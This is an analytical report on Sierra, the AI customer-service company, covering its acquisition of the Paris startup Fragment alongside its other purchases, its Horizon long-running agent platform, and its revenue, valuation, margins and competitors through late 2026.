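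Sierra's *Software Engineer, Agent*, which lists a salary in euros, describes an engineer who works directly with the client's leaders and is responsible for the agent from the first pilot through later improvements. The software industry calls people who work this way forward-deployed engineers, and Sierra's *No Priors* page promotes an interview in which Bavor discusses why they are the future. *Strategist, Agent Development (French speaking)* advertises a job in Paris designing agents with the engineers and advising clients on what to build. Sierra also calls itself "primarily an in-person company".

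τ^τ-Bench provides some further support, since it found that AI developers built better agents when they asked the client more questions. A call-centre supervisor in Lyon may be more likely to mention an unwritten rule to a French-speaking engineer sitting beside her than in a video call in English, but Sierra's figures don't test this. The company advertises launch times of six weeks for Next, eight for the insurer Cigna and ten for Singtel, a telecom company in Singapore. These figures don't show whether a nearby office sped up any of the launches.

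This way of working is expensive. The advertisement in euros offers €125,000 to €265,000 a year. Sacra estimates that Sierra charges about $1.50 for each resolved conversation, so covering a year's salary in the middle of that range would take the fees from roughly 150,000 conversations, excluding payroll taxes and computing costs. A large energy supplier could produce that many in a few weeks, but a small shop might never reach that number. Bordeaux lists the need for dedicated engineers as one of the risks to Sierra's growth and profit margins.

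### Receptive AI and Opera Tech

Sierra's advertisement lists experience as a founder, or as a startup's founding engineer, as an advantage. One way to hire such people is to buy their companies, and Sierra had announced two purchases of this kind before Fragment. It dates the Receptive AI announcement to 26 March 2025 and the Opera Tech announcement to 27 March 2026. Digital Today, relaying the technology news site TechCrunch, places both in late March as though they were days apart. The text of the Receptive AI announcement fits the 2025 date, because Sierra wrote that its voice product had been available only since October, and it had launched that product in October 2024.

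Receptive AI, founded by Ajeet Grewal and Venu Satuluri, made technology for voice agents. Sierra called the founders "exceptional technologists" and said it bought the company because it wanted the best voice capabilities. Within six months of its launch, voice had become Sierra's biggest channel. According to Bordeaux, voice overtook text only by October 2025. Both accounts can be right if voice was first the largest of several channels and later larger than all the written channels combined.

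By the day of the announcement, Sierra had already built Receptive's technology into its platform, so clients could create an agent once and use it for both phone and chat. Sierra did not publish the price or other terms. It posted a photograph of the Receptive team with Taylor and Bavor, but did not say how large the team was or what the founders' new jobs would be.

Opera Tech was a Tokyo startup that Keita Morikawa and Kiyohito Kunii founded in late 2024 to help large companies serve their customers with AI. SignalBase's *Enterprise Innovations Inc. Acquires OPERA TECH* (2026) describes the product more specifically as AI for contact centres, but the entry has the wrong buyer in its title, so it deserves little weight. If the description is right, Opera Tech's product overlapped with Sierra's.

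In explaining this purchase, Sierra called Japan one of the most demanding markets for business software, where companies expect precision and a long partnership. It said it valued the Opera team's local relationships and experience with leading Japanese companies. It did not mention adding Opera's software to its platform, and it again disclosed no terms. Fenwick, Sierra's law firm on the deal, lists specialists in technology, employee benefits, privacy and tax among the lawyers involved, as one would expect when a buyer takes on both software and staff.

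Sierra later confirmed that the Opera team had joined the company. Morikawa now leads agent development at Sierra Japan, according to *Growth Hub #16* (2026), Shibuya Startup Support's notice for an event that a Tokyo district office held in June. Sierra's job advertisements describe the same kind of work, and he already knew the Japanese market.

| | Receptive AI | Opera Tech |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 26 March 2025 | 27 March 2026 |
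| Product | Technology for voice agents | AI for customer service at large companies |
| Sierra's stated reason | Better voice capabilities | Local relationships and experience in Japan |
| Known use after the purchase | Software built into Sierra's platform | Team joined Sierra; Morikawa leads agent development in Japan |
| Terms | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

According to its own announcements, Sierra bought Receptive for a technical skill and Opera Tech to expand in a particular country. The organisers of the Shibuya event instead describe Receptive, Opera Tech and Fragment as a series of purchases in which Sierra sought teams that knew how to introduce agents to businesses in their own markets. That description fits Opera Tech well, but Sierra did not mention a particular market when it bought Receptive.

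The timing of Sierra's purchase in Japan also suggests a local purpose. Sierra bought Opera Tech sixteen weeks after announcing its Tokyo office, and Fragment a little over eighteen weeks after announcing its Paris office.

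## The acquisition announced on 23 April 2026

Taylor and Bavor put France in the title of their announcement. They wrote that European businesses were taking up AI early, that Fragment helped businesses grow with AI, and that its two founders would strengthen Sierra's work in France. Both men signed the post, but the passages in Customer Service Manager include the words "Bret and I", so Bavor is the one speaking. He probably also wrote Sierra's December post about the Paris office. Its unnamed writer remembers working on Google Cardboard, a folding virtual reality viewer invented by two French engineers in Paris, and can't think of a better place to build the next team.

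The claim that businesses in Europe are "proving to be some of the earliest adopters of applied AI", meaning AI used for particular tasks rather than AI research, is loosely worded. Taylor and Bavor are not quoted as giving any figure, and the claim could be true of a few dozen large banks and retailers even if most European companies adopted AI late. Sierra had some basis for it in its own sales, having claimed in February that its agents touched a quarter of European banking. But Sierra compliments almost every market it enters. It called Japan one of the most demanding markets for business software, and in August 2026 it described South Korea as home to some of the world's most complex businesses. The claim explains why Sierra wanted to be in Europe, but it is weak evidence that European businesses adopted AI early.

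Bavor says Fragment "helps businesses scale their operations using AI" and frees employees for "higher value work". The start-up profile copied in *Fragment* describes its customers more narrowly as fintech companies, and Genthial adds insurance technology firms. Bavor does not mention the handoffs, the part of Fragment's work closest to Sierra's. He also makes AI sound central to the product, although its best-documented features organised people's work.

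He then calls the founders "passionate about building better, more human customer experiences with AI". This is slightly odd praise, since Fragment's users were back-office staff checking documents. The phrase is a company slogan, so readers learn very little from it about Moindrot and Genthial. Sierra promised "better, more human customer experiences" when it bought Receptive AI, and used nearly the same words when it announced its offices in Paris and Madrid.

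Moindrot and Genthial were most likely joining the people who build agents for particular French companies. Bavor said their work would bring "valuable strength to our agent development efforts in France", and agent development is the name of a department at Sierra. When Sierra opened its New York office in May 2025, it said it was hiring "across agent development and sales", and the strategist it sought for agent development in Paris was to work directly with clients. Customer Service Manager's paraphrase, that the founders would bolster the company's engineering, points instead to research on Sierra's platform. Bavor gave neither of them a title in the quoted passages, whereas Sierra had named Kothari as head of the London office when it announced his appointment.

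### The undisclosed terms

Sierra did not disclose the price or whether it paid in cash, its own shares or both. It also did not say what would happen to Fragment's software or the clients who used it. The founders were the only people it named as joining. Fragment may have had no other staff, since Zero G Talent lists it as having "2+" employees.

The question about clients matters in practice because a lender that sends its doubtful applications through Fragment's task list can't switch the list off overnight. Its staff would have to go back to checking each system separately while applicants waited. The word "acquisition" can refer to buying a company or only some of its assets. If Sierra bought the company itself, the client contracts came with it, and Sierra had to honour them or end them according to their terms. If it bought only selected assets, such as the code, the contracts could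 have stayed with the old company for the founders to wind up.

Neither the founders nor Fragment's investors are known to have publicly provided the missing details. Moindrot's personal page describes Fragment as a new startup he is working on and doesn't mention Sierra. The copied start-up profile and Zero G Talent both list the company as "Acquired" but don't give the terms.

French company records are unlikely to contain the purchase price. In 2023 Y Combinator invested only in companies incorporated in the United States, Canada, Singapore or the Cayman Islands, so French founders who joined usually set up a foreign parent company, most often an American one, to own their French business. If Fragment had this structure, Sierra bought the parent, and the French register would show little more than a change of director at the subsidiary. If Sierra instead bought a French company directly,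 the two sides would normally report the price of the shares to the tax authority, which does not publish it. The smallest French companies can also keep their annual accounts confidential.

American law doesn't require Sierra to disclose more, because its shares don't trade publicly. A publicly traded company must tell its shareholders about any purchase large enough to matter to them, so that investors can value its shares. Sierra's investors can get its accounts privately under their contracts with the company, so it can choose what everyone else learns. It publishes its ARR and valuation, which help it attract clients and staff. Publishing what it paid for a very small company would mostly help other founders negotiate a sale to Sierra.

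Sierra's $10 billion valuation doesn't indicate what it paid for Fragment, because that figure is the value of the buyer. Fragment had raised somewhere between $500,000 and about $2 million, but a buyer may pay much more or less than a company has raised. As a hypothetical example, if investors had put in $2 million for 20% of Fragment, common terms would entitle them in a sale to the larger of their money back or their share of the price. They would receive $2 million whether the company sold for $2 million or $10 million.

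| Invented sale price | Investors receive | Founders receive | Part of Sierra needed to pay wholly in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $2 million | $1 million | 0.03% |
| $10 million | $2 million | $8 million | 0.1% |
| $30 million | $6 million | $24 million | 0.3% |

All three prices are consistent with the same funding, and Sierra could have paid any of them without noticeably affecting its own shareholders. The founders' return varies by a factor of 24 across them.

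The price may depend on which payments are counted. A buyer that wants the founders to stay often pays part of the money as shares that they receive over several years, and only if they remain employed. If Sierra had paid $3 million for the company and promised the founders another $3 million on those terms, a newspaper could reasonably have reported either $3 million or $6 million.

Datadog, an American company whose software monitors other companies' computer systems, also bought a French AI company, Adaptive ML, in 2026. Datadog is listed on a stock exchange, so it has duties to shareholders that Sierra lacks, although a listed buyer may group its smaller purchases together in its accounts. Adaptive ML made software that businesses use to train openly published language models for their own tasks. It had raised $20 million in 2024, ten times the higher estimate for Fragment, and its product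 was more technically specialised, so the two acquisitions were of different kinds.

### Second or third acquisition

Customer Service Manager calls the deal Sierra's "third acquisition in recent months", after Opera Tech and Receptive AI in late March. Fragment was Sierra's third publicly announced acquisition, but only the second of 2026. Sierra's own list of posts dates the Receptive AI announcement to March 2025, a year before Opera Tech's. The two announcements fall on consecutive calendar days, so the mistake could easily have come from overlooking the year.

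Sacra counts two acquisitions, Opera Tech and Fragment, and leaves out Receptive. This count is correct for 2026 up to April, though Sacra does not say it covers only that year.

Sierra bought one company for its voice technology in 2025 and then, a year later, two small companies in quick succession, each in a country where it had recently announced an office. The mistaken dating puts all three purchases within a month, which would suggest that Sierra was buying companies indiscriminately.

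### Hiring two founders

The simplest explanation is an acqui-hire, the purchase of a company mainly to employ its staff. In the quoted passages, Bavor describes the founders' future work but doesn't mention any plans for their software. Fragment was tiny, and its founders had unusually relevant experience. At MetaMap, they combined automated checks with human operators, which is close to what Sierra's engineers do when they fit an agent into a client's existing operation. Genthial's profile also mentions work on language models for healthcare, and Moindrot's says he came first in the entrance exam for the École polytechnique. Customer Service Manager lists the card issuer Brex and the identity company Clear among Sierra's clients, so some of Sierra's existing business was in fields the founders knew.

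Sierra could have tried to hire the two engineers without buying Fragment. At the middle of the pay range in Sierra's advertisement in euros, they would cost €390,000 a year together, before any shares or payroll taxes. An acquisition adds a purchase price and legal fees. Fenwick names at least sixteen lawyers who worked for Sierra on the Opera Tech deal. The Fragment deal may have needed only a few, but Sierra is unlikely to have taken on the extra work and expense just to fill two vacancies.

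But founders are harder to hire than other engineers. They have taken investors' money to build a company and have clients who depend on it, and walking out would damage their reputation with both. A sale gives the investors something back and lets the founders leave on good terms. The buyer also gets the rights to the code, so nobody can later complain that the founders reused it in their new job. Buying the company is therefore a reasonable way to hire two people, if the buyer wants those two in particular.

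The evidence for an acqui-hire is weaker when it comes to Fragment's product. A buyer that wants only the staff often closes the product and gives clients a deadline to move. Sierra is not known to have announced a closure or a deadline in April. It could have closed the product quietly, planned to keep it running or not yet decided.

### Buying the technology

Fragment's work on handoffs fits Sierra's product better than the announcement suggests. Suppose the tight shoes in the earlier example show wear, so the agent passes the customer's case to a shop employee. Fragment's software could have listed the case with the shop's other work, assigned it, measured how long it took and recorded who handled it. If the software also recorded the employee's decision and the reason for it, the shop would gradually build a record of how its staff treat worn shoes, which Sierra could use to teach the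 agent to handle similar cases.

Sierra has a financial interest in this because it usually earns nothing from a case that goes to a human operator. In the earlier example of an invented shop, staff handle 3,500 of the 10,000 monthly conversations. Each of those costs the shop $8, while Sierra charges $2 for each case its agent resolves. If the agent learned to resolve 500 of the cases that now go to staff, Sierra would collect another $1,000 a month and the shop would save $3,000 after paying it. Across hundreds of large clients, the added revenue could be worth far more to Sierra than Fragment's subscriptions.

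There was little evidence in April that Sierra had bought Fragment for its software. The passages quoted from the announcement mention no Fragment technology that Sierra would adopt, and a company that buys useful technology normally wants its clients to know, as Sierra did with Receptive.

Sierra may also have had little need for Fragment's code. It already had its own tools for handoffs and for learning from past conversations. The tasks on Fragment's list could wait for hours, unlike a customer on the telephone. Sierra's engineers would have had to rebuild much of the software to make it work inside Agent OS, and with the two founders who designed it on staff, they could as easily have started again from the same ideas. Sierra would then benefit from what Fragment had learned by employing its founders, without using its product, and an outsider could hardly tell the deal apart from an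 acqui-hire.

Several websites were much more definite. AI Agentic News' *Sierra Acquires YC-Backed AI Startup Fragment* states that Sierra will integrate Fragment's technology into its platform to make customer service more efficient and personal. InforCapital calls the strategic value "evident" and describes Sierra as "integrating Fragment's specialized AI workflow solutions", as though this were under way. Sacra says, more mildly, that the Opera Tech and Fragment deals deepened Sierra's technical capabilities. Nothing in the quoted announcement supports a plan to integrate the software or a large technical addition. These claims may be assumptions based on what usually happens when one software company buys another. Sacra's other statement, that Sierra bought Fragment "to expand agent-development capacity in France", is much closer to what Bavor wrote.

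### Entering the French market

Bavor emphasized geography. He began with European businesses, called Fragment "Paris-based" and ended with agent development in France. Sierra's Paris office was still new, and the company's purchase of Opera Tech, made when its Tokyo office was at a similar stage, is a close precedent.

Sierra justified the Opera purchase differently, though. It praised the Opera team's relationships with leading Japanese companies, but the quoted passages don't credit Moindrot and Genthial with similar relationships. No profile names a French client of Fragment. The company listed its prices in dollars, and Zero G Talent places it in San Francisco, so its clients may not have been mainly French. It sold to operations teams at fintech companies, and a list of small fintech clients would have been of little use in selling to the French aerospace, energy and luxury companies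 that Sierra had said it wanted to work with.

The founders' education might have helped more. The École polytechnique has trained many of the people who run large French companies, among them Bernard Arnault of the luxury group LVMH and Patrick Pouyanné of the energy company TotalEnergies. A degree from the school doesn't guarantee a contract with these companies, and Sierra has never given the founders' education as a reason for the acquisition. But the school is prestigious in France, and an American company with a new office there might benefit from sending a Polytechnique engineer to its first meetings.

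If Sierra bought Fragment to enter France, it was buying people who could do the work there rather than existing clients. The French explanation is therefore largely compatible with an acqui-hire, in which Sierra wanted the two founders for its Paris office. The wording of the announcement, the timing and Fragment's size all fit that account well. It leaves open how much Sierra also valued the founders' ideas about handoffs, which they would have brought to Paris even if nobody used Fragment's code again.

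## What followed, from May to December 2026

Little public information about Fragment appeared after the sale. *Fragment*, a copy of its Y Combinator profile, marks the company as "Acquired" but still describes Moindrot as its chief executive. VCBacked, another copy of Y Combinator's directory, lists Fragment as "Active" with a team of two. Such entries are often out of date, so it remains unclear whether the software still runs for the clients who used it in April. No closing date has come to light, nor has any sign that Sierra has offered the product to new clients.

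News coverage of Moindrot and Genthial also stops in April, and no later Sierra product, blog post or French client has any known connection with them. This is weak evidence about the founders, because neither Sierra nor its clients have much reason to name them if they build agents for French companies, as the announcement implied. Morikawa's job at Sierra Japan became public through a notice for a local event in Tokyo. The lack of mentions is better evidence about Fragment's software, because Sierra launched a product that summer in which handoffs to people are very important and did not mention Fragment at the launch.

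### Sierra in France and the rest of Europe

No French company has publicly appeared as a Sierra client. Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) names sixteen clients with roots in the nineteenth century or earlier. Four are European: the Spanish bank Santander and three British companies, the bank HSBC, the retailer Next and the publisher Pearson. Many French companies are old enough for the list, including Hermès (1837) and Cartier (1847), and Sierra had said it wanted to work with luxury houses. The absence of any French company suggests that Sierra had no well-known French client it was free to name. It could still have had undisclosed French clients, since it has hundreds of clients and many companies don't like to advertise their suppliers.

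Sierra was looking for business in Paris. Suveer Kothari, who had started as head of the London office, appeared as head of Europe at a technology conference there on 8 July. RAISE Summit's programme entry, *Fireside Chat with Suveer Kothari, Head of Europe at Sierra* (2026), advertises a twenty-minute talk on topics including product recommendations and managing subscriptions, and mentions no French client.

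The number of staff in Paris is also unknown. Sierra advertised for a sales leader, a sales engineer and a strategist in France, but the advertisements don't show whether anyone was hired. A company profile beside the advertisement for a Munich post, *Sales Director, DACH*, lists 162 employees for the whole company. That figure looks out of date for a business with so many offices, and it isn't broken down by city.

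Sierra's website has a French option, though on at least one page Sierra translated the menus but not the article. Its agents could already speak French before the Fragment deal, so we can't infer much about the founders' work from the website's French option.

On 14 August, Sierra announced its Munich office, which serves Germany, Austria and Switzerland. It had advertised jobs there since the spring. On 25 August it announced an office in Seoul, its eighth outside the United States. Sierra bought local companies in Japan and France, but no such purchase is known in the other six countries. Buying a startup was therefore an unusual way for Sierra to enter a market, which makes it more likely that Sierra wanted Fragment's founders in particular.

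### Horizon and the steps of a loan

Until July, Sierra's agents mostly dealt with one conversation at a time. On 16 July, twelve weeks after the Fragment deal, Sierra launched Horizon, a platform for agents that pursue a goal over days, weeks or months. Sierra's *The next Horizon in agents* calls the platform the company's most significant expansion since 2024. An American healthcare provider was helping to develop Horizon by using it to book patients with specialists. One appointment can take dozens of calls and texts with the patient, the specialist and the referring doctor.

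Horizon adds planning and a longer memory to Agent OS. Between contacts, the agent decides whether to call, write or wait. Its memory comes from a component that Sierra's *Rent the intelligence, own the relationship* calls Context Engine. This component combines the client's records with what the agent learns from each conversation. In lending, for example, it tracks which documents a borrower has already submitted.

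Sierra describes lending only in general terms, but U.S. Bank's *Your mortgage application is complete!*, a message to borrowers, sets out the stages an application must pass. Suppose a man starts an online mortgage application and gives up when the form asks for bank statements. According to Sierra's *Horizon*, the platform can treat this as a signal to contact him. It first checks whether he has opted out or already has an application in progress elsewhere in the business. It then messages him, using the lender's exact wording if the lender insists on it.

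He replies that he can't find the statements. Since August, customers have been able to connect a bank account during a conversation with an agent, through Sierra's partnership with Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to other software. He connects his, and when he phones two days later about his payslips, the agent has a record of what he has already sent.

The file then moves to the lender's staff. At U.S. Bank, a processor checks the information and orders an appraisal of the house and a title search, which looks for other claims on the property. An agent could place those orders and follow up on the results. An underwriter then examines the documents and decides whether the bank should lend. If she wants an explanation for a large deposit, the agent can ask the borrower for it, but she decides whether it is good enough. Calyx Software's *General outline for processing a loan file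 in Point* explains that she gives final approval only once the borrower has met all the conditions. The borrower must receive a final statement of the costs at least three business days before closing. Then he signs, the lender releases the money, and the title company records the mortgage and the deed.

A lender could automate more of this. Software already approves many simple loans, and Horizon lets each client define "where human sign-off is required", so how many people stay involved depends largely on the lender and its regulators. In the United States, people who take mortgage applications and negotiate terms for pay need a licence, so a lender has to decide how far an AI agent may go in discussing rates. In the European Union, including France, applicants refused by software alone can generally ask for a person to reconsider.

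Sierra has another reason to leave the approval to someone else. It counts "a loan originated" as an outcome it can charge for, so it earns nothing when a borrower sensibly decides against the loan. An underwriter employed by the lender can refuse a bad loan without losing her employer a fee.

How Context Engine learns also needs limits in lending. It usually does what has worked for similar customers, but it tries something different in a small share of cases, since otherwise it might keep using the first approach that worked fairly well. In Sierra's example, the system finds that shop customers with large unspent loyalty balances are gradually leaving, and that discounts don't bring them back. A lender could safely test whether borrowers prefer a text to a phone call, but testing different interest rates on similar borrowers could break laws against discrimination in lending.

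Errors matter more when a goal takes many steps. If an application needs thirty contacts and the agent handles each one correctly 99% of the time, it will complete all thirty without a mistake in only 74% of cases. Many mistakes, such as calling at a bad time, would be harmless, and a person could correct others. But Futurum's *Sierra’s Partnership with Plaid* lists reliability, including controlling invented answers, as the main barrier to deploying AI systems of this kind.

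There is some evidence that agents can help with loans. According to Sierra, Rocket Mortgage, a large American lender, handles $1 billion of loans a month with its agent, and home buyers who use the agent are four times as likely to complete the process. This comparison probably overstates the agent's effect, because people who are serious about buying a house are more likely both to ask questions and to finish the application, whatever answers they get.

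Fragment's founders knew this kind of work well. Their software managed tasks such as identity checks waiting for a reviewer, which are much like applications waiting for an underwriter. Moindrot and Genthial could have contributed to Horizon, but the similarity doesn't show that they did, because human sign-off is a standard feature of business software, and Sierra publicly credited a different startup.

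### Takeoff and Anon

On 23 July, a week after the launch, Sierra announced that it was buying Takeoff. Takeoff's chief executive, Aakash Thumaty, wrote that the two teams were building Horizon together. Takeoff was fourteen months old and had three people. Its ARR had grown from nothing in January to nearly $10 million in July, with several contracts worth over a million dollars each. CXM's *Sierra Acquires Long-Horizon Agent Startup Takeoff* adds that Takeoff was a San Francisco Bay Area company and had raised $15 million from the venture capital firm Matrix and the investor Lachy Groom.

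Lenders, healthcare companies and businesses in three other industries used Takeoff's agents. Thumaty says the agents outperformed competitors in direct tests, though he gives no scores. He had enough money to continue alone but sold because Sierra could bring the product to far more clients. He promised to keep working with Takeoff's existing clients, while Fragment's clients received no similar public promise.

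Thumaty also defends sending engineers to learn how a client works, which software investors often see as a sign of an unfinished product. He argues that nobody can design an agent to do a loan officer's job without knowing why borrowers stop answering, or which question to ask them first. He thinks a mediocre product with an excellent team to install it will beat a great product without such a team. He was explaining the sale of a company to Sierra, which employs many such engineers, so he had reason to take this view. Still, it is the best argument any of the sellers has published for the kind of job the Fragment founders probably took.

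Thumaty writes that he and Sierra's founders believed in "fully autonomous agents" doing human-level work, whereas Fragment's premise was to keep a human in the loop. One product can accommodate both beliefs, because an agent may handle a loan application except for the one decision that the lender reserves for an underwriter. But a company that expected people to handle much of the work would have had more use for Fragment's task lists.

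Sierra's next acquisition, announced on 5 November, was Anon, which built software that lets agents use websites as a person would. Agents need this because many of the services involved in a loan or a medical approval have no API, the interface through which programs exchange data. In *Sierra acquires Anon*, Mason (2026) writes that his company's agents could sign in, get past a second security check, fill out forms, work for hours on one task and recover when something broke. They had completed hundreds of thousands of complex tasks. Anon started with a personal assistant in 2023, then moved to selling the underlying tools. By the time of the announcement, it had raised more than $13 million and served hundreds of customers. Some of its largest clients were also Sierra's.

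Sierra has made five known acquisitions, none of which has a published price. Its August agreement with Plaid was a partnership, not an acquisition.

| Company | Announced | Place | What it made | Known size | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive AI | 26 March 2025 | Not stated | Technology for voice agents | Two founders named | Better voice capabilities |
| Opera Tech | 27 March 2026 | Tokyo | AI for customer service at large companies | Two founders named | Relationships and experience in Japan |
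| Fragment | 23 April 2026 | Paris | Task lists and handoffs for operations teams | Two founders; $500,000 to about $2 million raised | Agent development in France |
| Takeoff | 23 July 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Agents that work for days or weeks | Three people; $15 million raised; ARR of nearly $10 million | Building Horizon together |
| Anon | 5 November 2026 | Not stated | Agents that use websites | More than $13 million raised; hundreds of customers | Completing tasks that involve websites |

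Mason writes that Sierra gains the Anon team's expertise and "access to our technology". Taylor and Bavor promise nothing similar in the quoted parts of the Fragment announcement.

Part of the difference may come from who wrote the posts. Mason and Thumaty were describing companies they had built, and founders like to explain their own technology. But Sierra itself said that it had built Receptive's technology into its platform. In three of the five cases, the public learned that the deal included software or a joint product. In the other two, Opera Tech and Fragment, it heard only about people and a country. Mason wrote of "access", which could mean a licence rather than ownership.

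### Sierra's money, and Fragment's share in it

On 4 May, eleven days after the Fragment announcement, Sierra said it was raising $950 million at a valuation of over $15 billion. *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts that valuation at $15.8 billion. On 30 October, Sierra reported that ARR had passed $400 million, with more than $150 million of it added in the third quarter. The date of the post suggests that the quarter ran from August to October, before Black Friday and Christmas, so holiday shopping probably didn't inflate the figure. On 23 November, Sierra announced that it was raising another $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, in a round led by Greenoaks and Lightspeed Venture Partners.

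Sierra's valuation roughly doubled in under seven months, and so did its revenue. Based on Sacra's estimate of $200 million in ARR in May, the valuation was about 75 times ARR in both the May and November rounds, down from more than 200 times in October 2024.

None of this growth can be credited to Fragment. Investors don't settle a $950 million round in eleven days, so they must have agreed to much of it before the deal became public. Fragment's revenue was also too small to matter. Even a hundred clients on its $1,000-a-month plan, which would be surprising for a company of its size, would have brought in only $1.2 million a year, or 0.3% of Sierra's ARR in October. Even Takeoff, which had far more revenue, would account for less than a fifteenth of what Sierra added in the third quarter.

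The founders may have helped in ways that Fragment's old revenue doesn't reflect. To account for 1% of the $200 million rise in yearly revenue since May, they would have had to bring in $2 million a year, or about 1.3 million resolved conversations at Sacra's estimated fee of $1.50. Outsiders can't check their contribution because Sierra doesn't publish revenue by country, but the growth has more obvious sources. Stanciuc reports that Guardian, an American insurer, recently gave Sierra's agents a million dental calls a year. In June, Sierra also gained the security certification it needed to sell to American federal agencies.

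### Doubts about margins and competition

Sierra has announced its revenue but not its profit or loss, and a company can lose a lot of money while its ARR grows rapidly. Whether Sierra is profitable is a more pressing question because Horizon's clients pay for results, while Sierra pays for the tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for using their models.

In a hypothetical example, Sierra's agent pursues 1,000 loan applications for several weeks. Models and phone calls cost Sierra $4 per application, and the lender pays Sierra $60 for each loan that closes. If 100 loans close, Sierra collects $6,000 and keeps $2,000 after costs. If interest rates rise and only 50 close, it collects $3,000 and loses $1,000, even though the agent worked just as well. A higher fee would protect Sierra, but the lender would then compare it with the cost of its own staff.

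Taylor and Bavor addressed fears of an AI bubble when they announced the November round. They wrote that some of the world's oldest and most regulated companies were adopting AI the fastest, and that these companies were becoming more efficient and growing. This is a reasonable answer to doubts about demand, but not to doubts about margins, because a bank can save a great deal with an agent that its supplier runs at a loss. They also argued that charging for outcomes keeps Sierra's interests aligned with its clients'. It does give Sierra an incentive to improve the agent, but it doesn't show what each outcome costs Sierra to deliver.

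Charging for outcomes no longer sets Sierra apart. Zendesk, whose software many support departments already use, is moving toward the same pricing, and CXM reports that Adobe sells an AI customer experience product without charging per seat. In June, Salesforce, which Taylor once helped run, agreed to buy Fin for $3.6 billion. Salesforce can offer Fin's agent to businesses that already keep their customer records in its software, and some of them are presumably Sierra's clients or prospects.

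The companies that make the models are another possible threat, since Sierra pays them for many of the models it uses and they could sell customer service agents themselves. Taylor responds that everyone has access to the models, but not to a company's memory of its customers. In a CNBC interview quoted in *Sierra Horizon* (Stone, 2026), he said this memory "doesn't go to the model makers" or to competitors, and that all of it should belong to the client. Stone considers this Horizon's biggest competitive advantage.

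The promise of ownership protects the client better than it protects Sierra, because a bank that owns the whole record could, in principle, take it to another supplier. Sierra would keep the bank only if the record were hard to use elsewhere, which would weaken that promise, or if Sierra's agents made better use of it than other suppliers' agents. Taylor would presumably give the second reason, and the ARR figures are at least consistent with it.

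Customers are also starting to use their own AI agents to contact businesses. In October, Sierra and Meta introduced the Personal Agent Protocol, a shared standard for these interactions. By 13 November, it was enabled for all users of Muse, Meta's personal agent, and available to every shop on Shopify, which hosts online stores. Sacra explains that a retailer can choose which outside agents to admit and limit what each may do. This gives Sierra a part in conversations it would otherwise have had no control over, but it may also raise Sierra's costs, because a personal agent can keep asking for the same refund and Sierra usually earns nothing from failed attempts.
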